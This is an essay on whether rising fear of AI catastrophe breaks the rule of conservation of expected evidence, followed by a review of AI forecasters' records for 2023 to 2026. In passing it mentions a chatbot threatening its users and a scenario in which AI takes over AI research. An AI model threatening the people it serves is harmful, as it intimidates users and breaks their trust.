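Katja Grace suggested an example to Carlsmith in which a woman in a boat on a river thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there isn't one, a sign after the first mile will say so. If there is a waterfall, she thinks there is a 10% chance that it is big and would kill her, and a 90% chance that it is small and she would survive. Her credence that she will die is therefore 80% × 10% = 8%.

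After a mile, she has an 80% chance of finding no sign and raising her estimate to 10%, and a 20% chance of seeing the sign and dropping it to zero. The weighted average is still 8%, so she obeys the rule. But she can predict that she will probably become more worried about something she thinks won't happen.

This is consistent with the principle of predicted improvement, which says only that she should expect her credence in the truth to rise on average. Suppose she will survive. She gives 72% to a small waterfall and 20% to none, so the chance that she finds no sign is 72/92, or about 78%. After the first mile, her credence in dying is then 0.78 × 10% = 7.8% on average, slightly less than the 8% she started with.

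Grace's other example is a long car journey planned for three o'clock, with a 10% chance that the trip falls through. If the whole drive carries a 1 in 10,000 risk of an accident, the traveller's credence that she will have an accident today should start at 0.9 in 10,000. It should rise as the hour approaches and nothing cancels the trip, reaching 1 in 10,000 when she sets off. It should then fall as the remaining distance shrinks, to 0.5 in 10,000 at the midpoint.

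A credence can also rise several times in a row without any mistake. Suppose a skeptic thinks AI doom is 10% likely if AI research gets through the next five years without stalling, and 0% likely if it stalls. She gives research a 90% chance of getting through each year. Her credence starts at 0.9⁵ × 10%, or 5.9%, and each year without a stall multiplies it by 1.11, taking it to 6.6%, 7.3%, 8.1%, 9% and then 10%. She therefore has a 59% chance of growing more worried five years in a row, which would look like the steady drift that critics complain about even though she had made no mistake.

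But the total rise can't exceed one divided by the probability she first gave to the whole sequence, however many steps it has. That limit is a factor of 1.25 in the boat example and 1.7 in the five-year example. Carlsmith says that if the woman in the boat finds no sign and her probability of dying jumps to 50%, she must have learned something about the size of the waterfall, but so far the river looks as she expected. The same applies to a person who expected a fluent chatbot and became several times more afraid when it arrived.

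The example also depends on when the evidence arrives. If the woman could hear a big waterfall from a mile away, silence should reassure her. Carlsmith expects some signs of danger from AI to show up early, but he thinks things might look fairly fine until just before they go wrong. He recalls a worried person saying in 2018, "I will accept empirical arguments for concern, but only a priori arguments for comfort." That policy violates conservation of expected evidence, because if finding empirical signs of danger would raise concern, looking for them and finding none should bring some comfort.

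### Learning about a process that changes slowly

American interest rates fell for much of the period from 1981 to 2019, and professional forecasters kept overestimating them. Their year-ahead forecasts of the three-month Treasury bill rate were too high by 0.7 percentage points on average. An error in one direction tended to be followed by another in the same direction, and forecasters usually revised their forecasts too little. Economists, including Nordhaus, have taken such patterns as a sign that forecasters don't make full use of their information. *Learning About the Long Run* (Farmer, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2021) shows that people who follow Bayes' rule perfectly can produce the same patterns.

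The usual tests assume that forecasters know the process that generates the data, including its exact parameters. Farmer and colleagues give their simulated forecasters only the general form of the process. The interest rate y in quarter t has two parts:

y_t = μ_t + x_t

Changes in μ are permanent. Changes in x are temporary, and a fraction ρ of x carries over into each new quarter. A forecaster who knew both parts would predict a rate of μ_t + ρ^h × x_t for h quarters ahead. But she sees only the total, so whenever the rate falls she has to judge how much of the fall will last. Her judgement depends on γ, the share of the variance of new shocks that comes from permanent ones. If she thinks γ is small, she will treat most of each fall as temporary and predict a recovery. If the falls last, she will be wrong in the same direction repeatedly. She will also be slow to discover her mistake,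 because quarterly changes provide little evidence about the long run.

The simulated forecasters started in 1951 with a wide range of beliefs about γ, averaging 9%, and updated on the actual interest rates. Their forecasts a year ahead were 0.51 percentage points too high. They made the same runs of errors as the real forecasters and revised their forecasts just as timidly. Farmer and colleagues also ran simulations in which they set the true process themselves. These errors appeared when forecasters began by expecting changes to fade too quickly, and the opposite errors appeared when they began by expecting changes to last too long. Neither kind appeared when their initial beliefs were centred on the truth. Forecasters who started with wrong beliefs were still far from the truth after 70 years of learning.

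Farmer and colleagues chose the 1951 beliefs by searching for those that best reproduced the real forecasters' errors. The match therefore shows only that correct learning could explain the record. Still, the beliefs they found were reasonable for 1951, because the United States had spent most of its history on a gold or silver standard and the yield on British long-term government bonds had not gone above 6% since 1727. Forecasters who started with much vaguer beliefs would have been about equally accurate. A pattern that is obvious in hindsight can also be useless to forecasters at the time. Farmer and colleagues cite research in which past revisions "predicted" errors in the historical record, but adding those revisions to a forecasting model made its predictions of new data worse.

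Repeated updates in one direction can be compatible with conservation of expected evidence. For example, a forecaster might think there is an 80% chance that AI progress will be slow, at 5 points a year on some index of ability, and a 20% chance that it will be fast, at 15 points a year. She would then predict a rise of 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 15 = 7 points in the first year. If progress is fast, the first year's result will beat her forecast by 8 points on average, and later results will also tend to beat her updated forecasts until she learns the true pace.

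How long that takes depends on the noise. If yearly results scatter around the trend with a standard deviation of 10 points, each year adds 10² / (2 × 10²) = 0.5 on average to the logarithm of her odds on fast progress. She needs to add 1.39 to get from odds of one to four to even odds, which takes about three years. With a standard deviation of 20 points, it takes about eleven. At even odds she will forecast 10 points a year, which is still 5 too low. Throughout this period, her expected error was zero under her own probabilities, because she thought slow progress was more likely, and slow progress would have produced errors in the other direction.

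This is a good excuse for people who underestimated the pace of AI more than once. In 2020 they had only a few years of data on how quickly budgets grow, algorithms improve and lower loss turns into useful skills. The excuse is weaker for predictions of the loss itself, because the scaling curves were very regular, and Farmer and colleagues expect learning to be fast when a process is regular. It also covers only errors that the forecaster can't predict. If after several years she expects the next result to beat her forecast too, she should raise the forecast until she no longer expects that.

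Slow learning does much less to justify a change of mind about danger. People could compare each year's models with the previous year's, but they had no yearly measurements of how hard it would be to control a system more capable than any that existed. Slow learning about the pace of AI can raise someone's credence in doom by making advanced AI seem closer, but the limit in the boat example applies here too.

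### Evidence that a person hasn't worked through

The theorem assumes that a person already sees everything that follows from what she knows, which nobody does. If A logically implies B, the laws of probability require her to be at least as confident of B as of A. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) applies this to the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows from basic arithmetic, so a perfect Bayesian must be as sure of it as she is that 1 + 1 = 2. A sensible person who hasn't calculated the digit would give it a probability of 10%.

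In 1967 the philosopher Ian Hacking proposed a less demanding standard, under which a person's credences only have to fit together given the logical connections she has discovered so far. He argued that the betting arguments for the laws of probability support no more than this. A bookmaker can profit from someone who doesn't know a theorem, but only because he knows more mathematics than she does, much as he could profit from knowing the result of a race. By this standard, a person who works out a consequence of what she already knew has learned something, and her credences can change as a result.

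Garber applied a similar idea to a puzzle about science in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1983). Astronomers had known for decades that Mercury's orbit didn't fit Newton's theory when Einstein showed in 1915 that general relativity explained it. Physicists took this as strong support for the new theory. But they were already certain about the orbit, and under Bayes' rule, evidence that already has a probability of 1 can't change the probability of a theory. In Garber's solution, as *Inductive explanation and Garber-style solutions to the problem of old evidence* summarises it, the scientists instead update on the proposition that the theory implies the old evidence.

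The scaling papers were old evidence by November 2022. Suppose someone had read them but never worked out whether the trends would bring human-level AI within twenty years. She thinks there is a 30% chance that careful study would persuade her of this. If it did, she would put the probability of doom at 12%, and otherwise at 4%. Her credence in doom today should therefore be 0.3 × 12% + 0.7 × 4% = 6.4%. An evening with ChatGPT then prompts her to study the question, and she concludes that the trends would bring human-level AI in that time, so her credence rises to 12%. It has nearly doubled, mostly because of papers she read two years earlier.

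The ceiling on updates also applies to updates that come from thinking. If thinking moved her from 1% to 10%, she should have given that result at most a 10% chance beforehand. She also wasn't entitled to assume that thinking would make her more worried, since it might just as well have revealed a flaw in the argument for doom.

Philosophers disagree about how to describe this kind of learning in Bayesian terms. The scaling curves made rapid progress likely but didn't strictly imply it. *Inductive explanation and Garber-style solutions to the problem of old evidence* argues that recent attempts to extend Garber's method to such looser connections are unsound or poorly motivated. Howson, in *Putting on the Garber Style?*, argues that the method can't solve the problem at all and that ordinary Bayesian reasoning can. Under either objection, a reader of the scaling papers could still have learned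 something by thinking about them.

Garrabrant and colleagues worked out how much of the rule still holds for such a reader. They treat a thinker's credences as prices in a market. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true, so a credence of 60% is a price of 60 cents. Each day a theorem prover adds to the list of proved statements, and the prices change. They call the thinker a logical inductor if no trading strategy that a computer can run efficiently could make unlimited profits at these prices while risking only a limited loss. They proved that a computer program can meet this standard, though a very inefficient one.

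Many of the familiar laws then follow, including a version of conservation of expected evidence that they call "No Expected Net Update":

P_n(φ_n) ≈ E_n(P_f(n)(φ_n))

The left side is the thinker's credence in statement φ_n on day n. The right side is the credence it expects, on day n, to have in φ_n on a later day f(n). The sign ≈ means that the gap between them shrinks towards zero as n grows. Intuitively, if the price reliably rose between the two days, a trader could get rich by buying early and selling late. *Logical Induction* (2016), a longer paper by the same researchers, adds that if the thinker knows what credences its future self will have, it learns to adopt them promptly.

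The rule still applies to someone who learns by thinking, but only in the long run. The theorem puts no useful limit on how long that takes, so one late discovery doesn't violate it. Garrabrant and colleagues also say it is unclear whether a logical inductor makes good use of old evidence, as a reader of the scaling papers had to.

The traders suggest that, in practice, a thinker should correct any pattern in her own beliefs that is easy to spot. Nobody in 2020 could easily have calculated GPT-4's bar exam score from a loss curve. But a person who had reconsidered AI three times and become more worried each time could easily have noticed that and allowed for it.

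This defence explains more of the alarm than the boat example does. It fits Cotra, whose 2022 revision came mostly from further thought, and Bengio, who by 2019 had understood the argument for danger but not absorbed it. But anyone who relies on this defence has to admit that their earlier estimate was unfinished. They also can't present ChatGPT as the evidence that changed their mind, since its main effect was to make them think about evidence they already had.

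### Distrusting one's later self

The theorem covers a person's actual later beliefs only if she expects to update properly. The Reflection principle, which Bas van Fraassen proposed in 1984, has no such condition. *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* states it as

P(H | P_new(H) = r) = r

Here P_new(H) is the credence she will later have in H. Her current credence in H, conditional on P_new(H) being r, should be r. Her credence today must therefore equal the average of the credences she might have later, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is.

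Van Fraassen argued that a bookmaker can use trades like those in the GPT-6 example to guarantee a profit from anyone who violates the principle. The woman in that example is certain to lose money even if she considers every price fair when she accepts it. She loses 24 cents on each dollar of the doom ticket, which is the 80% chance that she will change her mind multiplied by the 30-point gap between her two credences.

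Critics soon produced cases in which the principle gives bad advice. In 1991 the philosopher David Christensen imagined a drug that makes people certain they can fly. Someone about to take it should not conclude that she will be able to fly. He also pointed out that a bookmaker can guarantee a profit by betting with each of a husband and wife who disagree, and nobody thinks this obliges the couple to agree. A person's present and future selves may be no more obliged to agree with each other. In the same year, William Talbott used the example of ordinary forgetting. A man who has just eaten spaghetti knows that in a year he will have forgotten this dinner and will give only a low probability to having eaten spaghetti that night, but he shouldn't doubt now that he ate it.

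*Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* reports that most philosophers find the principle implausible. In 2009, Rachael Briggs proposed limiting it to people who are certain they will update correctly on true evidence. Briggs holds that for anyone else, the losing bets reveal self-doubt, which is less blameworthy than incoherence. The woman has predicted that she will reason badly, and the bookmaker makes money because she is right. Briggs also offered a test for distinguishing betting arguments that reveal incoherence from those that reveal self-doubt, but *Diachronic Dutch book arguments* objects that it misclassifies some cases of self-doubt.

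A person can distrust her later beliefs even when she expects them, on average, to match her current ones. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a thinker that gives a statement 50% credence and is certain that it will later discover the truth and then believe the opposite. Its expected later credence is also 50%, but it would be foolish to defer to its future self. They therefore prove separately that a logical inductor comes to trust its own later credences.

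Someone who distrusts her future judgment can reasonably expect a large shift in her stated probability. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 60% chance that the next AI model will frighten her into putting the probability of doom at 40%, and a 40% chance that it won't and she will say 5%. She believes that her frightened self will exaggerate, and that such a model would justify only 10%. Her credence today should be 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 5% = 8%, but she expects to state an average of 0.6 × 40% + 0.4 × 5% = 26% next year. She has no reason to raise her credence now, even though she foresees an average rise of 18 points.

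But she can use this defence only while she believes that 40% would be an exaggeration. If the model arrives and she goes to 40% and stands by it, she no longer thinks that her frightened self reasons badly, so she needs another defence of her old 8%. Hinton and Bengio stood by their new fears, so distrust of their later selves can't explain why they hadn't been afraid before. The defence suits someone who felt a jolt on trying ChatGPT, had expected to feel it, and didn't change her stated credence.

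### Ambiguous evidence

Kevin Dorst, a philosopher at MIT, goes further and claims that a rational person can expect her credence to shift on average in one direction without expecting to reason badly. *Contra Kevin Dorst's Rational Polarization*, a rebuttal on the forum LessWrong, quotes his argument. One of his examples is a student who is 50% sure that guns increase safety and is about to go to a liberal college. She knows that students there tend to become more liberal, and she doesn't expect to be an exception. Dorst says that she can reasonably stay at 50% while expecting her credence to fall.

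He attributes such shifts to what he calls ambiguous evidence, which leaves a rational person unsure what it is rational to think. His main example is a word puzzle in which a person has a few seconds to decide whether an English word fits a string of letters with gaps. "Planet" fits P_A_ET, but no word fits P_G_ER. If she finds a word, she knows what to believe, but if she doesn't, there may be no word or she may have missed an obvious one.

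Haley knows that a fair coin decided whether her string has a solution, and that she will find half of the solutions that exist. The table shows her credence, once her time is up, that the string has a solution.

| What happens | Chance | Standard Bayesian answer | Dorst's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is a word and she finds it | 25% | 100% | 100% |
| There is a word and she misses it | 25% | 33% | 67% |
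| There is no word | 50% | 33% | 33% |
| Average | | 50% | 58% |

The two accounts differ only when Haley misses a word. Dorst supposes that strings with a solution look subtly word-like. He thinks a rational person would respond to this quality even though she can't be certain she is seeing it. If he is right, Haley can expect to move from 50% to 58%.

The rebuttal argues that Dorst never settles what Haley observes. In his model, a string looks word-like exactly when it has a solution. If she can detect that quality, she should be certain there is a word whenever a string has it. If she can't, her credence can't depend on it, and after finding no word she should be at 33% whether she missed one or there was none. Her average credence is 50% whether or not she can detect the quality. Partial clues don't help Dorst either, because Haley could say in advance how likely each clue is with and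 without a word, and the ordinary theorem would then apply.

A commenter on the rebuttal added a betting argument. Suppose Haley expects her credence in a word, and so in heads, to average 52% after the search. The commenter buys two things from her: a ticket that pays $1 on heads, for 50 cents, and the right to receive a ticket that pays $1 on tails after the search, for 48 cents. He has then paid 98 cents for a guaranteed $1. With the 58% in the table, he would pay only about 92 cents. Haley could refuse to sell the second ticket so cheaply today, but it is hard to see why she would if she expects it to be worth no more than that to her in a few seconds.

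The rebuttal makes the stronger argument about the word puzzle. Whether a rational person can always tell what her evidence supports remains in dispute, and Dorst denies that she can. According to the rebuttal, people's beliefs often shift predictably in practice because nobody can maintain consistent credences about all the evidence she might meet, but this is a failure of rationality.

If Dorst is right, his argument could extend to AI. A chatbot that threatens its users is easy to recognise as a bad sign, while months of uneventful use are hard to interpret. People might then tend to become more alarmed for the same reason that Haley tends to become more confident that there is a word. But the shift in his model is only about eight percentage points from a starting probability of 50%, and it depends on the reassuring evidence being the ambiguous kind. The model therefore does little to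 justify someone becoming several times more afraid in one evening.

### When action changes and credence doesn't

Someone may sign an open letter or move to a job in AI safety without any change in her credence in doom, though people often infer from such actions that she has changed her mind.

In 2024 Scott Alexander argued that people should learn very little from most dramatic events, because a sensible forecast already includes them. His main example is whether COVID came from a laboratory. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that laboratory leaks cause a pandemic in 33% of decades or in 10%. Her forecast of such a pandemic in a given decade is 21.5%. If she learns that COVID came from a laboratory, her credence in the higher rate rises to about 77%, and her forecast for the next decade rises to about 27.5%. If she learns that it didn't, her forecast drops to about 20%. Alexander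 says that anyone who would ban dangerous virus research at 27.5% should probably ban it at 20% too, so the origin of COVID hardly matters to the decision.

He applies the same reasoning to the attacks of 11 September 2001. People could have estimated from earlier attacks that an enormous one would come perhaps once in fifty years. They could then have asked whether, when it came, they would wish they had spent more on prevention. If so, they should have spent more beforehand, and if not, they had no reason to change course afterwards.

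People who learn too much from one event can also swing between opposite mistakes. After Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, critics told the effective altruism movement, which included both him and Alexander, that it should call out deceptive chief executives early and that companies need strong boards. A year later OpenAI's board tried to remove Sam Altman and failed, and critics drew nearly the opposite lessons. Alexander thinks people learn to judge such cases well only by looking at many of them.

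He allows several exceptions. Hurricane victims need aid even if the hurricane changes nobody's estimate of how often hurricanes strike. An event can remind people to add years of neglected data to an old estimate, or show that their whole model was wrong. Some events are so improbable that a single instance should change people's estimates a great deal. And some facts aren't draws from a known distribution. For example, a person whose spouse cheats at the first opportunity has learned what the spouse is like.

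ChatGPT fits his main argument less well than a terrorist attack does. He assumes that events arrive at a fairly steady rate, but AI was improving every year, and many people had not forecast a fluent chatbot. For people who had last looked at AI in 2020, ChatGPT was a reminder to catch up on the data. For those who had thought such a chatbot nearly impossible, it justified a large update. His argument applies fully to people who had predicted something like it.

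Even they may have had good reason to act differently afterwards. Alexander says that people learn little from dramatic events but can use them to coordinate. Many people in Hollywood already knew that the producer Harvey Weinstein abused women. When the accusations became public in 2017, everyone who wanted to act could see that others would act with them, and a campaign that had seemed hopeless could succeed.

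The same can happen with AI. Suppose a donor has put the probability of doom at 5% since 2020. A campaign for safety rules would cost her $1 million, and she values its success at $10 million. In 2021 she thinks the campaign has a 2% chance of success, so it is worth $200,000 to her and she does nothing. In 2023, with newspapers full of warnings, she puts the chance at 20%. The campaign is now worth $2 million to her, so she pays for it, even though her credence in doom is still 5%.

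Letters, donations and career changes after ChatGPT are therefore weak evidence that people violated conservation of expected evidence. The need to coordinate can explain those actions, but it can't justify someone who says that her own credence in doom went up, because newspaper warnings affect what a campaign can achieve far more than whether AI will escape human control.

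## Whether forecasters kept being surprised in the same direction, 2023 to 2026

People who had underestimated language models before ChatGPT could respond by expecting faster progress. If they adjusted by the right amount, their forecasts after 2022 should have been too high about as often as too low. This is easier to check than for earlier years because more people recorded numerical forecasts with deadlines. Broadly, the forecasters who followed AI most closely erred in both directions in 2025, and their forecasts were more often too low in 2026.

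### Two forecasters' dates

Daniel Kokotajlo, who wrote the 2021 scenario that foresaw popular chatbots, and Eli Lifland, another forecaster, have two of the longest personal records. In April 2025 they and several colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research in 2027. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists Kokotajlo's and Lifland's median arrival dates for artificial general intelligence, which they define as AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The last row of the table applies the shift of about a year and a half from the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*.

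| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022, before ChatGPT | 2029 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| Mid-2024 | 2027 | 2035 |
| Around the end of 2024 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | end of 2030 | start of 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

Kokotajlo moved his forecast to 2027 when he joined OpenAI in late 2022. He kept it there for two years, through GPT-4 and the first reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. He had expected something like ChatGPT, so he had little reason to change his forecast.

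Lifland moved his forecast earlier five times in a row, by 29 years in total, the same one-way pattern Nordhaus found among economic forecasters. Some of his reasons are better than others. In July 2022 he wrote that he and other forecasters had "badly underestimated progress on MATH and MMLU". He no longer remembers exactly why he went from 2050 to 2038 and then to 2035, though he mentions GPT-4, Cotra's revised forecast and time spent around people who expected AI sooner. Being around those people gave him only weak evidence about AI, and he could have predicted that it would move his forecast earlier.

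### The forecasting survey for 2025

In December 2024 the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, invited people to forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025, and 421 did. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to extremely bad outcomes. This group was more likely than most to have already adjusted its expectations after ChatGPT. Epoch AI reviewed the results.

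| Question | Value at the time | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended machine-learning problems (RE-Bench, where 1 is an expert's score) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Fixing real software problems (SWE-bench Verified) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybersecurity competitions (Cybench) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Simple computer tasks (OSWorld) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Very hard mathematics (FrontierMath) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
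| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

These forecasters did far better than those in Steinhardt's contest did on MATH. Four of the five test scores were above the median forecast, two of them only slightly. If each score were equally likely to be above or below the median, at least four of five would be above it about 19% of the time, so the scores are only slight evidence that the group was still too cautious. The forecasters also had some help, because OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 soon after the survey opened, and o3 raised the FrontierMath record from 2% to 24%.

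Forecasters' largest miss on a test was on Cybench, where they were 20 percentage points too low. Judging by the explanations they left, some had not extended the existing trend, and many thought companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores because these would attract scrutiny. Their forecasts for SWE-bench Verified were too high. They reasoned that companies train hard for that test and that scores climb quickly in the middle of the range. Epoch AI thought those arguments were sound and could not fully explain why scores stopped at 81%.

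The forecasters were furthest off on revenue, which grew 4.8-fold. The starting figure in the survey was outdated, but even with the correct one, about $6.4 billion, those who expected revenue to triple would have forecast only $19 billion. In contrast, they expected public concern about technology to rise much more than it did.

Only a few questions were even indirectly about danger. The median forecaster gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological and nuclear risks from medium to high, which it did. Many forecasters had not expected models to give non-experts meaningful help with such weapons. Epoch AI mentions a separate study in which superforecasters and biology experts made the same mistake, by a wide margin.

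Ajeya Cotra came third in the survey. Her 2020 forecast for advanced AI had assumed much slower progress than followed. She reports in Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter about AI, that in 2024 she overestimated progress on nearly every test except FrontierMath. She also predicted revenue of about $17 billion, which was too low.

### Why dates moved later in 2025

During 2025, Kokotajlo's median moved later by about three years, and after April, Lifland's moved later by four. Metaculus's date for general AI went from July 2031 to November 2033, according to the careers charity 80,000 Hours. In January 2026, Rob Wiblin, the charity's podcast host, tried to explain the change.

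Wiblin's main explanation is that training reasoning models on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer, mostly didn't make them better at messier work such as booking a flight or organising an event. Many people had hoped the skill would carry over. One senior employee at an AI company told Wiblin that this result had moved his own dates later, because broad carry-over had been one of the routes to very fast progress and he could now largely rule it out. Conservation of expected evidence requires this kind of update from anyone whose early date relied partly on that route.

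The other reasons concerned computing power. Wiblin thought that more than two-thirds of the reasoning models' improvement came from running them for longer on each problem, and that companies could not keep increasing that time at the same rate. The researcher Toby Ord estimated that reinforcement learning on long problems might use computing power only a millionth as efficiently as the older training on text. Both points suggested that the gains of 2024 and 2025 would not be repeated.

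Kokotajlo and Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, had further reasons for changing their forecasts. Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic persuaded Kokotajlo with an argument about the gaps between doing well on benchmarks and automating real work, and Kokotajlo later said that events were moving somewhat more slowly than in the scenario. Lifland corrected errors in their forecasting model and took account of evidence that AI tools had slowed some programmers down. According to 80,000 Hours, the first version of the model didn't account for improvements getting harder to find, and including this moved the dates one to two years later. That part of the change corrected a mistake in their reasoning and didn't depend on AI progress in 2025.

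The new model gave later dates than one of the AI Futures Project's forecasters intuitively expected. He went with the model, writing, "I think probably it is my intuitions that are wrong". A reader quoted this back to the project and asked why anyone should trust forecasters who did not trust themselves. His situation was the reverse of Carlsmith's, whose gut feeling had lagged behind his explicit belief. Three months later the forecaster and his colleagues moved their dates earlier again.

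### The reversal in early 2026

Wiblin later said his January explanation might be the worst-timed thing he had ever published. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, and over the following weeks many programmers found they could leave it to carry out whole projects. Claude Opus 4.6 followed in February.

Much of the forecasting in 2026 relies on a measure from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR first found that the time horizon of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and noted that growth might have sped up in 2024.

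In April Kokotajlo moved his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. An automated coder is AI good enough that a leading AI company would rather lay off its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. Both had assumed time horizons doubled every 5.5 months. After METR revised its measurements and tested new models, Kokotajlo shortened this to 4 months and Lifland to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the time horizon an automated coder would need, from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

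*We need Git for AI Timelines*, a forum post, objects that this last change accounts for about half of Kokotajlo's 18 months and that "impressed" hardly explains it. The estimate of half is roughly right, because going from three years to one removes about 1.6 doublings, or six to nine months at the rates he had used. Anyone could check the measurements behind his change to the doubling time, but readers can't tell what he saw in Opus 4.6 or whether he should have expected it.

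In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, says he had expected progress in 2026 to be a little slower than in 2025, because he thought 2025 had benefited from easy gains in reinforcement learning. Then Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 both did much better than he expected. He did not update much on this, since some models are bound to beat a forecast. But Opus 4.6 also beat his expectations, and the next two versions of Codex probably did too. He raised his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to a little under 30%.

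His reasoning is sound, because one good model may be luck but several in a row suggest that he had misjudged the trend. The size of the change is also not surprising, since a credence can have up to a 50% chance of doubling.

Greenblatt also explained his error. He had expected AI's time horizon to be about four times longer on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check than on METR's tasks, but it now looked about 20 times longer. On such tasks a model can write its own tests and keep improving its program until it passes them, so a bad decision along the way does little harm. He had known that companies could train models more easily on checkable tasks, but had underestimated how much the models could use the checks while working. He also reported evidence on the other side, especially that models still had poor judgement, which was improving more slowly than their other skills.

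### Cotra's forecasts for 2026

On 14 January 2026, Cotra published median forecasts for several quantities at the end of 2026. The second row is for the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale.

| Quantity | Starting value | Median forecast | Latest reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest 50% time horizon | 4 hours 49 minutes | 24 hours | up to 27 hours (November) |
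| Epoch Capabilities Index | 154 | 169 | 174 (November) |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $30.5 billion | $110 billion | first two alone on course for over $200 billion (July) |

By early March she thought the first forecast was much too low. METR had estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a range of 5 to 66 hours, and the model had solved 14 of the 19 longest software tasks at least once. She wrote in Planned Obsolescence that it was no longer plausible that AI would fail half the time at 24-hour tasks after ten more months of progress. Her new guess was more than 100 hours.

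So far her first forecast looks better than her correction. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that public models could reach time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The comparison is rough, because METR had to build new tasks once models had nearly exhausted the old ones. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) calculates that systematic errors in the estimates of how long people take could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Applied to 27 hours, this gives a range of 12 to 62 hours, which includes 24 but not 100.

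She was too low on the other two quantities. For the index, she had extended the recent trend of 15.5 points a year, but Epoch's newsletter of 11 November reports a rise of 20. Her previous revenue forecast had been too low by nearly a factor of two, yet she still expected slower growth than the year before. Even another 4.8-fold rise would have given only $146 billion. A final figure of around $200 billion would be below her 80th percentile of $300 billion, but it would make this her second large underestimate in a row.

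Cotra also named five tasks that she gave AI about an 80% chance of completing by the end of the year, and five harder ones that she gave about 20%. In August she graded them in Planned Obsolescence (2026). AI had finished a Pokémon game and solved the hardest problem at the Mathematical Olympiad, and could probably produce a passable visual novel from a one-paragraph request. A coherent four-minute video looked likely by December. She couldn't tell whether AI could organise a child's birthday party, but it was nowhere near planning a wedding for 100 guests. It was also unclear whether AI could produce a paper for a top mathematics journal, because it had proved results that seemed good enough but might not have been able to explain them well.

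She concluded that AI was reaching the milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. A simple count suggests a smaller error. Her probabilities implied five successes out of ten by the end of December, or three by mid-August at a steady rate. By mid-August there were three, or four counting the mathematics paper. But a count doesn't measure how far AI exceeded a threshold, and in mathematics it did so by a wide margin.

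Her probability that AI research would be fully automated by the end of 2026 barely moved. She said 10% in January, heard from other forecasters that this seemed high, and in March again thought 10% was about right. In August she added that tasks that are easy to describe are also easier for AI, so early success on them should not automatically raise her estimates for the more extreme milestones.

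### Extending the old trend or the new one

Extending a trend would have helped with several of these errors, but forecasters had to choose which trend to extend. The table shows projected time horizons for different doubling times, starting either from about one hour in March 2025 or from Opus 4.5's 4 hours 49 minutes in November 2025.

| Assumed doubling time | From March 2025 to November 2026 | From November 2025 to December 2026 |
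|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 7 hours | 17 hours |
| 5.5 months | 12 hours | 25 hours |
| 4 months | 32 hours | 46 hours |
| 3.6 months | 47 hours | 59 hours |

In March 2025, a forecast based on the long-run trend would have put the time horizon for November 2026 at about 7 hours, a quarter of the figure METR reported, while one based on the faster trend since 2024 would have been nearly right at 32 hours. The old trend had changed, but in early 2025 only a few models provided evidence of this.

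Cotra's forecast of 24 hours corresponds to a doubling time of about 5.5 months, the same as Kokotajlo and Lifland had used. In effect, all three forecasters gave some weight to each trend. Their forecasts could be too low repeatedly even if they had reasoned well in January, as with the forecaster who has to learn whether progress is slow or fast. By November the faster trend had much more support. Kinniment and colleagues put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, and ErnestScribbler found that it changed by less than 10% under every variation of the analysis, although the horizons were less certain.

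Other forecasters expected the faster trend to end. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on METR's revised data, put growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. It predicted a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of computing budgets. Greenblatt had expected a slowdown for a similar reason. Neither slowdown had arrived by November 2026, although the first forecast has another year to run. Extrapolating the trend would have been more accurate here than relying on a plausible argument that growth would slow.

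In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin sorted the year's evidence by whether it had surprised him. By July he counted five reasons to expect advanced AI sooner, including useful agents, soaring revenue and new evidence that thinking time was less of a drawback than he had believed. He didn't count the growth of time horizons, which was impressive but on the trend he expected. AI's continuing trouble with messy work, such as running a café in Stockholm, was a reason to expect advanced AI later. Overall, his forecast moved about one year earlier. He also quotes Paul Christiano, who said in March that AI was at about the 90th percentile of his own 2021 timelines, apparently meaning that it had advanced faster than in roughly nine out of ten of the futures he had imagined.

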